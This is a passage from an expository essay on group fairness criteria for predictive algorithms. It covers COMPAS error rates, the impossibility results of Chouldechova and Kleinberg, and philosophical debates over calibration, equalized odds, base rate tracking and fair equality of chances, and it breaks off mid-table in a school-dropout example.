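# Group fairness criteria as evidence of fairness rather than conditions for it

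## What group fairness criteria measure and why they conflict

Group fairness criteria apply to systems that make predictions about people. Each criterion requires some statistic of a system's results to be equal across social groups, such as black and white defendants or men and women applying for a loan. One such statistic is how often the system labels harmless people as dangerous. Researchers and auditors use the criteria to check software that helps decide on bail, credit, hiring and university admission, often without being able to see how the software works. The technical literature contains at least twenty of these criteria and often calls them "definitions" of fairness.

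Scholars disagree about whether group fairness criteria deserve to be called fairness criteria. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that, for each criterion, some fair systems fail it and some unfair systems pass it, but that the result can still be evidence about fairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had made a similar point about error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), where she argued that a gap between groups is "not constitutive of unfairness" but gives reasons to suspect it.

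Detective work illustrates the difference between a condition and a piece of evidence. Suppose someone has been stabbed to death. A necessary condition for being the killer is something true of every possible killer, such as having been within reach of the victim, so an alibi in another city clears a suspect. A sufficient condition is something true only of the killer, such as having been filmed stabbing the victim. Fingerprints on the knife handle are neither necessary nor sufficient, because the killer may have worn gloves and a cook who used the knife that afternoon would have left prints too. The police still have good reason to dust the handle, because killers leave prints on the weapon more often than innocent people do. The prints are therefore evidence of guilt, but they can lose their force if the police learn that the suspect had been cooking with the knife.

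### Counting errors

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a person the system correctly predicted would have some outcome, and a false positive (FP) is one it wrongly predicted would have it. A true negative (TN) is a person the system correctly predicted would not have the outcome, and a false negative (FN) is one it wrongly predicted would not. A "positive" outcome can be undesirable; in criminal justice, it is usually a new arrest.

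The best-known counts of this kind concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, in 2016, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the results for defendants with two years of follow-up:

| | Low risk (score 1–4) | Medium or high risk (score 5–10) | Total |
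|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 (TN) | 805 (FP) | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 (FN) | 1,369 (TP) | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 (TN) | 349 (FP) | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 (FN) | 505 (TP) | 966 |

Nearly all the statistics in the debate are fractions of these numbers, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath.

| Statistic | Fraction | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
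| Base rate | (TP+FN) / everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated medium or high | (TP+FP) / everyone | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP+TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN+TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP+FP) | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN+FN) | 65% | 71% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. It reflects the group and the arrests made in it, and the tool doesn't affect it. False positive and false negative rates are calculated among people with the same outcome. Of the black defendants with no new arrest, for example, COMPAS had rated 45% as medium or high risk. Predictive values are calculated among people with the same rating. Of the black defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% had a new arrest.

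The false positive rate, the share of people without a trait who are predicted to have it, is easy to confuse with 1 − PPV, the share of people predicted to have the trait who lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. ProPublica, in a reply to its critics, once described its false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones as shares of the "higher risk" defendants. Those shares are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white ones, so using the wrong denominator reverses the racial disparity.

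### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most group criteria belong to one of three families. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) writes them as equalities between conditional probabilities. Let A be a person's group, Y the actual outcome (1 or 0) and D the system's prediction, or the decision that follows from it. The vertical bar means "given that".

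Independence requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(D = d | A = 1) = P(D = d | A = 0)

A bank satisfies demographic parity if it approves loans for the same percentage of men and women, regardless of who would repay. COMPAS did not satisfy it in Broward County, where it rated 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Separation applies the same comparison only among people with the same actual outcome:

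P(D = d | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = d | Y = y, A = 0)

For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The bank meets this criterion if men who would repay get loans as often as women who would repay, and men who would default get loans as often as women who would default. Some researchers require only one of the two, such as equal false positive rates.

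Sufficiency swaps the places of outcome and prediction:

P(Y = y | D = d, A = 1) = P(Y = y | D = d, A = 0)

Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same prediction, the outcome be equally frequent in each group. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that the groups have equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values. Equal positive predictive values alone are called predictive parity. The term "sufficiency" comes from statistics and has nothing to do with sufficient conditions, so whether meeting the criterion is sufficient for fairness is a separate question.

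When a system gives scores, sufficiency becomes calibration by group, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires people with the same score to have the outcome equally often in each group. The strong form also requires that frequency to equal the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome in every group. This makes sense only for scores that can be read as probabilities. Fleisher prefers the weak form, since matching the score to the frequency looks more like accuracy than fairness. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, is less sure that accuracy and fairness can be separated so cleanly. Suppose that only half the people a tool scores at 0.8 reoffend, in both groups. The tool satisfies the weak form, and neither group does worse than the other, but it treats everyone with that score as more dangerous than the facts warrant,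 and they might reasonably complain.

Calibration by group does not guarantee predictive parity once a cutoff is applied to the scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that scores above the cutoff may be distributed differently in each group. For example, in Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's reanalysis of ProPublica's COMPAS data, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, rearrest rates for white and black defendants were 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high one. The gap grows to 59% against 65% when the two categories are pooled, because 46% of the black defendants in the pool had a high rating, compared with 32% of the white defendants.

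### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. Its reporters matched names and birth dates to court records and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. About 7,200 people had a long enough follow-up to be included in the error counts. The false positive rate, which made the news, was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

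Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that July. Its central point, as Hellman summarises it, was that a black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The company said that an unbiased scoring rule will naturally produce different error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. It also objected to ProPublica's cut-off, which grouped medium and high scores together. But ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the company's own user guide, according to which agencies take more interest in both medium and high scores than in low scores, and adds that counting only high scores increases the disparity to about three to one.

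Flores and his co-authors, who worked at a university, a research institute and the administrative office of the federal courts, defended the tool from outside the company. They objected partly to the method, arguing that COMPAS makes no yes-or-no predictions that could be false because it sorts people into bands of probability. Established standards for educational and psychological tests look for bias in the relation between score and outcome, and they found none there. The chance that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than one without was 69% for white defendants and 70% for black defendants, and a given score went with roughly the same likelihood of rearrest in both groups. But their own tables also show the disparity that ProPublica had reported. On their slightly smaller sample, the false positive rates are 22% for white defendants and 42% for black defendants,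 or 5% and 14% if only high scores count as positive predictions.

The two sides also ran their regressions in opposite directions. ProPublica predicted the score from race, age, sex, criminal history and later arrest, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants who matched them on the other variables. Flores and colleagues predicted later arrest from the score, age, sex and race, and found that race added nothing significant once the score was in the model. They thought ProPublica had its variables backwards, since the score comes before the arrest. Hellman describes the difference most clearly, as one between starting with the score to see how well it predicts reality and starting with reality to see how well the score captured it.

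Both sides had therefore calculated their figures correctly, using data on much the same people. However, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the two-year data set inflated its recidivism rate to 45.1%, when the corrected rate is 36.2%. The mistake affects the base rates and predictive values that the tool's defenders relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

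People may care about different figures depending on their role. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova quantifies the effect on defendants with a deliberately crude sentencing rule under which everyone rated high-risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, then with the Broward gap of 21 percentage points, black defendants who would not reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

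### Why the criteria conflict

One would like a tool that satisfied both sides. Chouldechova shows in a line of algebra why there was none to be had. Write p for a group's base rate and TPR for the true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system catches (1 − FNR). Out of N people, the system catches TPR × p × N. If a fraction PPV of its positive predictions is right, then every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiply these to get the number of false positives, divide by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome, and N drops out:

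FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose PPV and TPR are the same in two groups. The only thing left on the right-hand side that can vary is the base rate, and if it varies, the false positive rate has to vary with it. Here are two groups of 1,500 people each, with PPV at 0.75 and TPR at 0.8 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 750 | 300 |
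| True positives | 600 | 240 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 750 | 1,200 |
| False positive rate | 27% | 7% |

In both groups, three quarters of positive predictions are correct, and the system identifies four fifths of the people who have the outcome. But people without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly predicted positive if they are in the group on the left. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to be biased.

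A developer can remove the gap in false positive rates, but doing so increases other errors. The developer could issue many more positive predictions in the group with the low base rate, until 320 of the 1,200 people without the outcome are false positives. That group's false positive rate would then also be 27%, but its positive predictions would be right only 43% of the time, against 75% in the other group. Alternatively, the developer could issue far fewer positive predictions in the group with the high base rate. That can lower its false positive rate to 7% while keeping its positive predictions right 75% of the time, but the system then identifies only 150 of the 750 people with the outcome.

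Under the formula, an imperfect system applied to groups with unequal base rates can have predictive parity and either equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, but not both. Fleisher makes the stronger claim that calibration by group conflicts with equal false positive rates even if false negative rates differ. He is right about a tool with only two possible scores, unless its positive predictions are never wrong. But a tool with ten scores can be calibrated by group and have equal false positive rates at one chosen cut-off, as long as the false negative rates may differ.

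For COMPAS, the formula also splits the gap in false positive rates into three factors. The rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the slightly better predictive value for black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. The remaining factor of 1.38 comes from the tool having flagged 72% of the black defendants with a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones. Applying one cut-off to two groups produces roughly this pattern when one group's scores are higher.

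ProPublica misapplied this relation in its technical response. It noted that the likelihood ratio, TPR divided by FPR, was lower for black defendants (1.61) than for white defendants (2.23), and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. The odds of reoffending given a higher score are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the base-rate odds, which were higher for black defendants.

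*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores, with no cut-off involved. The first of its three requirements is calibration by group in the strong form. The second, "balance for the positive class", requires people with the outcome to have the same average score in each group. The third, "balance for the negative class", requires the same for people without the outcome. The two balance requirements apply separation to average scores. All three requirements can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

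The reasoning is short enough to give here. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Under strong calibration a group's overall average score equals its base rate p, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p·(1 − x + y) = y.

For fixed x and y, this equation has a single solution for p, so both groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is when x = 1 and y = 0, because both sides are then zero for any p. In that case, prediction is perfect, since everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0.

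Neither exception helps much in practice. Few systems that predict human behaviour are close to perfect. When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three requirements but won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as their score is guaranteed to meet them, but it doesn't distinguish between people. Accepting approximate equality doesn't help either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can nearly meet all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

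### Testing a system and training one

The theorems' implications for fairness depend on how people use the criteria, and Fleisher distinguishes two uses. One is testing a finished system. ProPublica found that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates and concluded that it was biased. This proves bias only if equal false positive rates are a necessary condition for fairness. Otherwise, COMPAS could still be fair despite its unequal rates.

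The other use is in building a system. Machine learning adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to make its errors on past cases as small as possible. A developer can constrain this process to minimize error only among models that also satisfy a criterion such as separation. Scantamburlo and colleagues also describe developers who alter the training data beforehand, and others who leave the model alone and set a different cut-off for each group afterwards. A developer who then declares the product fair because it meets the criterion is treating the criterion as a sufficient condition for fairness, one that only fair systems meet.

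A definition would serve both purposes, since it gives conditions that are necessary and together sufficient. That may be why the criteria are commonly called definitions. But some people who work with them don't take the word literally. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a developer can impose a constraint just because they believe it makes a bad system less bad.

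The impossibility results are a much stronger objection to treating the criteria as necessary for fairness than to treating them as sufficient. If separation and sufficiency were both necessary, no imperfect system could be fair to two groups with different base rates. Some people may accept that conclusion, but anyone who thinks fair prediction is possible in such cases must deny that both criteria are necessary. Two criteria that never hold together could still each guarantee fairness when met. Showing that a criterion doesn't guarantee fairness requires an example of an unfair system that meets it. The theorems also don't establish which of the conflicting criteria is unnecessary, and they are compatible with the view that exactly one of them is required everywhere.

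## The view that one criterion is required of every fair system

Each of three group criteria has defenders who consider it the one that every fair system must meet. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Robert Long favour calibration by group. David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds (also called separation). Benjamin Eva proposes base rate tracking, under which two groups' average scores may differ by no more than their base rates do.

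A single fair system that fails a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. Real systems make poor test cases because people seldom agree that any of them is fair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) therefore invents a system that he thinks nobody could call unfair.

### People, Coins, and Rooms

Each person in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second lottery sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Hedden's algorithm reads the label, gives the person that number as a risk score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

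Suppose room A has 12 people with coins of bias 0.75 and 8 with coins of bias 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins of bias 0.6 and 10 with coins of bias 0.4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies. In room A, 9 of the 12 people predicted to get heads get heads, and so does 1 of the 8 predicted to get tails. In room B, the figures are 6 of 10 and 4 of 10.

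| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 3/4 | 6/10 = 3/5 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 | 6/10 = 3/5 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

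Independence fails because the algorithm predicts heads for 12 people in one room and 10 in the other. Separation fails because both error rates differ between the rooms, and sufficiency fails for the yes-or-no predictions because both predictive values differ. Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and the algorithm violates ten of them. Half the people in each room get heads, so unequal base rates can't be the cause. The same rule makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there have probabilities of heads close to 0.5, while those in room A are far from 0.5 and easier to predict.

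The exception is calibration by group. Three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, as do an eighth of those with a score of 0.125, and so on. The strong form of the criterion holds however the coins are distributed, because each person's score is their chance of heads. The weak form holds here only trivially, because the two rooms have no score in common.

That is due to the particular numbers Hedden chose, and regrouping the coins removes it. Suppose room C combines two copies of room A with one of room B, and room D combines one copy of A with two of B. Each has 60 people, a base rate of one half and all four scores, and each score has the same frequency of heads in both rooms. The other criteria still fail. The false positive rates in C and D are 33% and 37%, the false negative rates are 20% and 30%, and the positive predictive values are 71% and 66%.

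One might object that predictions about coins are neither fair nor unfair, because nothing depends on them. Hedden answers that one could attach prizes to the predictions without being unfair to anyone. He adds that some beliefs seem to wrong people even when nobody acts on them, such as the belief that a black guest at a club must be a member of staff.

He considers only whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of the group they belong to, and he denies only that violating one of the ten criteria amounts to such unfairness or guarantees it. A violation may still be prima facie evidence, for example that an algorithm relies on group membership or on a proxy for it. The strength of the evidence depends partly on the groups' base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each contains. But he does not think a violation is itself a small unfairness that other merits can outweigh,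 because the coin algorithm seems to him perfectly fair, not just fair on balance.

### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's algorithm relies on a fact about each person's own coin, and real systems rarely have anything like it. To predict whether an applicant will default, for example, a bank looks at what other applicants with similar incomes and debts did. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, explains that one can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times but can't test a person this way. She and her co-authors accept Hedden's argument as far as it goes, but argue that the criteria he rejects could still be necessary for systems that judge people by other people's data, which include nearly all systems built with machine learning.

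So the objection would not save the claim that every fair system must have, say, equal false positive rates, but it might save the narrower claim about fair machine learning systems, which is the one most people care about.

Fleisher replies with a modified version of Hedden's case. Suppose a factory makes coins in runs, and all the coins in a run have the same bias. Someone labels each coin according to how earlier coins from its run landed, and the predictions then help distribute a scarce good that society has decided to hand out by lottery. The labels now come entirely from other coins' records, and something important depends on them. The case is otherwise the same as Hedden's, and it still looks fair.

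This meets the objection as stated, but it does so by stipulating that all the coins in a run have the same bias. People who share an age and a criminal record are not so alike, which is often why people resent being judged by what others did. Suppose instead that half the coins in a run have a bias of 0.9 and half 0.5, so that all of them are labeled 0.7. Someone holding a 0.5 coin now has a complaint, but it has nothing to do with the room she is in, so Hedden's point about the rooms still holds.

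The messier coins create a problem for his exception, though. If the lottery happens to send more of the 0.9 coins to room A, coins scored 0.7 will land heads more often there than in room B. Calibration by room then fails too, even though the algorithm is no less fair to either room than before.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, sympathise with a different objection, which is that Hedden's algorithm has access to objective chances, whereas nobody ever knows the objective chance that a defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. They suspect that equalized odds was therefore not meant to apply to problems like Hedden's coin example. They also cite Søgaard and colleagues, who object that one cannot evaluate Hedden's algorithm on a fresh random sample, the usual practice in machine learning.

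The complaint about samples has some force. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates because he thinks flukes should not count against an algorithm, but his uneven rooms are a fluke. If a lottery divided those 40 coins into two rooms of 20, room A would get exactly the coins he gives it about once in 138 billion draws, and most draws would produce much more similar rooms. A defender of equal false positive rates could say that the criterion applies to the whole process, including the lottery, and that this process satisfies it. But Hedden doesn't need the lottery. If an usher deliberately sent everyone with a clear-cut coin to room A, reading the labels would still not treat anyone worse for being in room B.

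Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which the people scored by any accurate algorithm that predicts reoffending are randomly assigned to two rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room, even if society treated some of these people unjustly in the past. The main remaining difference, which Hedden grants, is that race and gender shape people's lives, including the features that an algorithm uses, whereas the rooms don't affect the coins. This is a good reason to take a racial gap in error rates more seriously than a gap between rooms, but it doesn't make equal error rates necessary for fairness.

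### Calibration and the meaning of a score

Calibration by group survives the coin example, but this is weak support for it, so Hedden adds the positive argument that a score should have the same value as evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Suppose a judge detains everyone who scores 7 or more, and that 70% of white defendants with a 7 would reoffend but only 50% of black defendants with a 7. Her single cut-off on scores then amounts to a different cut-off on risk for each group, and she may detain black defendants who are less dangerous than white defendants she releases. Long similarly argues that miscalibrated scores give people the wrong degree of confidence about a defendant, and so lead them to the wrong threshold for action. Hedden and Fleisher both note that fairness may require only the weak form of calibration.

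Calibration can require an algorithm to use group membership, which can be uncomfortable. Hedden imagines people holding unlabelled coins, all of bias 0.1 in room A and all of bias 0.3 in room B. An algorithm that ignores the room can only give everyone the same score, which would correspond to a different bias in each room. To be calibrated, it has to take into account which room, and so which group, each person is in. If calibration and blindness to group membership can't both be necessary for fairness, Hedden would rather give up blindness.

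Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the idea that calibration gives scores the same meaning. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a tool can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu's example has eight groups of equal size, all of whose members have a score of 8:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
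| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each percentage is the share of people in that group who have the outcome. The average is 80% for black people, for white people and at each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20. Her score of 8 indicates a probability of 80% if one considers only her race, 67.5% if one considers only her sex, and 70% if one considers her race, sex and age together. Calibration by race does not determine which of these probabilities applies to her.

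Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person falls into many classes with different frequencies, and it's unclear which frequency gives the probability for that person. Anyone who infers from calibration by race that a black and a white defendant's scores mean the same thing has assumed that race is the right class for both. Hu thinks that assumption is almost certainly false, since it would mean that no further fact about either defendant should change one's estimate. Someone with a general method for finding each person's right class could look up the probability directly and would not need the assurance of calibration.

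Calibrating for more groups helps only up to a point. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* presents multicalibration, a technique for keeping a model consistent with the statistics of many overlapping groups at once. But Hu points out that for any imperfect tool, one can define a group of just the people it gets wrong, and the tool will not be calibrated for them. Stewart (2024) states the result exactly in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*. Only perfect prediction meets the strong form of calibration for every possible group. The weak form holds for every group whenever no two people with different outcomes share a score, so giving everyone a different score is enough to meet it, however absurd the scores are.

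A defender might instead make the weaker claim that calibration gives scores the same meaning across groups on average. Hu replies that this does little to reassure the individual being scored, who is not an average member of any group.

Hu claims to have shown only that the usual reason for requiring calibration fails, not that calibration is unnecessary for fairness. That reason also fails when a score violates calibration. Suppose that among people with a score of 8, 90% of men and 60% of women reoffend, whatever their race. If four fifths of the black defendants with an 8 are men and four fifths of the white ones are women, then 84% of the black defendants and 66% of the white ones will reoffend. The score is miscalibrated by race, but a black man and a white man with an 8 are equally likely to reoffend. A defender of calibration can still say that scores shouldn't be systematically too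 high or too low for certain groups, such as races, because of how society has treated them. But that is a moral reason for choosing those groups, and it no longer follows from what a judge can learn about a defendant from a score.

### Equalized odds as a demand of procedure

Equalized odds addresses a complaint that calibration does not. A defendant who got a high rating but would not have reoffended can object that people in another group who also would not have reoffended were less likely to be rated high. This can happen even when the ratings are accurate. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024), which defends equalized odds against Long, describes a tool whose "high" predictions are always right for both men and women but that catches a larger share of the true cases in one sex than in the other.

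In a passage that Hu quotes, Long answers that such defendants can complain about the error, but that the false positive rate does not show that their group put them at higher risk of it. Room B, for example, has the higher false positive rate, but nobody in it would have done better in room A, because they would have had the same coin with the same label.

Grant's revised criterion avoids Hedden's coin example by changing what counts as a mistake. The ordinary version compares the prediction with what happened later, so a person whose coin had a 0.75 chance of heads but landed tails is a false positive. Grant compares the decision with whether the person qualified for it at the time. Sometimes a person qualifies because of a disposition, such as posing a low risk of reoffending, which they have or lack regardless of what they later do. In Hedden's example, people qualify for a heads prediction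 if their coins favour heads. The algorithm predicts heads for all of them and no one else, so its error rates are zero in both rooms.

On this view, procedural fairness requires equalized odds. People who are equally qualified for release or a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a related argument about risks of error rather than rates of error, but argues that equal risks alone give the wrong answer in some cases and adds conditions about causes. Grant's version also explains why marginalised groups would so often be the ones to suffer. Poverty and exclusion produce misleading evidence. A patchy work history may raise a defendant's risk score when it mostly reflects a lack of jobs nearby, so low-risk people from poor areas will look dangerous more often than low-risk people from rich ones.

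However, nobody can check the criterion directly. ProPublica could count who was arrested again, but no data set records who was disposed to reoffend at the time of the decision. A court could use all its evidence well and still be unfair by this standard without any way of knowing. Grant accepts that procedural fairness is partly hidden from us in this way. The false positive rates in the COMPAS dispute are therefore at best indirect evidence about whether COMPAS met the revised criterion.

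### Base rate tracking

Eva's criterion compares group averages. If S is a group's average score and p its base rate, base rate tracking requires that

S(A) − S(B) = p(A) − p(B)

This view rests on the idea that an algorithm may treat two groups differently only to the extent that they really differ. Suppose 10% of loan applicants with a short credit history default and 5% of those with a long one, regardless of age. If 80% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones have a short history, their default rates are 9% and 6%. Now suppose a bank gives a risk score of 0.5 to everyone with a short history and 0.05 to everyone with a long one. The scores satisfy weak calibration, because applicants with the same score default at the same rate whatever their age. But the average scores are 0.41 for younger applicants and 0.14 for older ones, a gap of 27 percentage points when the default rates differ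 by only 3.

Cases like this are the best argument for base rate tracking. Strong calibration would also catch the exaggeration, but a bank that overstated everyone's risk by the same 10 points would violate strong calibration and not base rate tracking. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports Eva as holding that weak calibration is not enough for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. If a medium or high COMPAS rating counts as 1 and a low rating as 0, COMPAS violates base rate tracking on ProPublica's figures, since the average ratings of black and white defendants differ by 24 percentage points and their rearrest rates by 12. This is a crude way to turn the ratings into numbers, and other ways could give a different gap.

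The coin example also satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score is 0.5 in both rooms, the same as the base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that any system that meets strong calibration also meets base rate tracking, so no distribution of correctly labelled coins could violate it. Eva published the criterion after Hedden's paper, so it was not among the eleven that Hedden tested.

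Base rate tracking has other weaknesses. It forbids ignoring a real difference between groups as well as exaggerating one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fairness sometimes calls for ignoring differences. Airports screen every passenger's bag even though some passengers are more likely to carry something forbidden, and many people would think it less fair to single those passengers out. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a tool overstates the risk of half a group and understates the risk of the other half, the group's average may be exactly right, but the people whose risk it overstated still have reason to complain. Hu adds that using a group's base rate to decide how to treat one of its members raises the reference class problem again. Eva says certain groups matter because of their special social and historical importance, but this does not make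 a group's average true of the people in it.

Equalized odds and base rate tracking can't both be necessary either, for the same reason as separation and sufficiency. Let x and y again be the average scores of people with and without the outcome, each the same in both groups. Subtracting the base rate from a group's average score then gives

S − p = y + p·(x − y − 1)

Base rate tracking requires this quantity to be equal in both groups. If their base rates differ, it can be equal only when x − y = 1. For scores between 0 and 1, this means x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Since strong calibration implies base rate tracking, Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case. Grant acknowledges that the revised version of equalized odds normally conflicts with calibration too.

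Someone who chooses equalized odds over calibration can still keep a little of what made calibration attractive. Nielsen and Stewart propose a criterion called spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. It rules out a tool that gives everyone in a group a score above 0.25 when only a quarter of them have the outcome. An imperfect tool can satisfy both spanning and equalized odds even when base rates differ. But spanning is a very weak requirement, since a tool can meet it by giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1.

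## The view that the setting decides which criterion is required

The defenders of calibration, equalized odds and base rate tracking are all looking for a criterion that every fair system meets. Perhaps there is none, and fairness requires calibration in some settings and equalized odds in others. Fleisher calls this view contextualism. Contextualists need to explain what about a setting makes a criterion necessary there, since otherwise they have only a list of verdicts about cases. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) give the most developed explanation in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They derive both separation and sufficiency from one principle, which is roughly that equally deserving people should have equal prospects, whatever their group.

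### Fair equality of chances

The principle applies to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedures, in which one can say in advance what a just result would be but the procedure doesn't always produce it. Criminal trials are an example, because courts should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes fail to. Elections don't fit this definition, because nobody can say beforehand which candidate justice requires.

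Loi and colleagues call a procedure unfair only if its mistakes tend to favour one socially salient group over another. They reason that every wrongful conviction is unjust, but if every unjust result made a procedure unfair, no imperfect procedure could be fair. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects how others treat a person in many areas of life, as with race or religion. On this view, courts may still be fair if they convict innocent people born on odd dates more often than innocent people born on even dates. But if they convict 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, the gap seems unfair to Loi and colleagues, even if it is caused by something durably correlated with race rather than by race itself. They answer Hedden's coin example in the same way, since the people in a room are not a socially salient group.

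Let U be the advantage or disadvantage that a person gets from the procedure, let J be whatever justifies giving some people more than others, and let A be a person's group, as before. Fair equality of chances requires, for every value j,

E(U | J = j, A = 1) = E(U | J = j, A = 0)

E is the expected value, or average. J might be need, effort or contribution, and the principle leaves the choice among them to other theories of justice. "Deserving" just means having a high value of J.

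The "chances" are averages over groups. The principle would be satisfied if half of the equally deserving people in each group were certain to get a benefit and the other half were certain not to. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness would require each individual to have the same chance. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi therefore reject an attempt to justify criteria such as equal error rates as applications of Broome's theory.

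Loi and colleagues claim only that the principle is necessary for fairness. A lottery always satisfies the principle, though it gives many people things they don't deserve. A procedure that makes as few mistakes as possible can still violate the principle if those mistakes fall mostly on one group.

### From the principle to the criteria

Which criterion follows depends on what one substitutes for U and J:

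| Criterion | Advantage (U) | What justifies unequal treatment (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The decision, D | The actual outcome, Y |
| Sufficiency | The actual outcome, Y | The decision, D |
| Independence | The decision, D | Nothing |

For separation, put D for U and Y for J:

E(D | Y = y, A = 1) = E(D | Y = y, A = 0)

D is always 0 or 1, so its average is the share of people who get a positive decision. So among people with the same outcome, that share must be the same in both groups, which is separation.

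Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school, using a statistical model to predict which children will leave before finishing secondary education. Suppose justice requires giving the money to all and only the children who would otherwise leave, and the money is worth the same to everyone who gets it. The advantage is then the decision to pay, which is justified only by the fact that the child would otherwise leave. Among children who would otherwise leave, the chance of getting the money should therefore be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay.

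This has an awkward consequence when one group has a higher dropout rate. Suppose there are 1,000 black and 1,000 white pupils, and the model selects 75% of those who would leave and 20% of those who would stay:

| | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave without the money | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, get the money | 300 | 150 |
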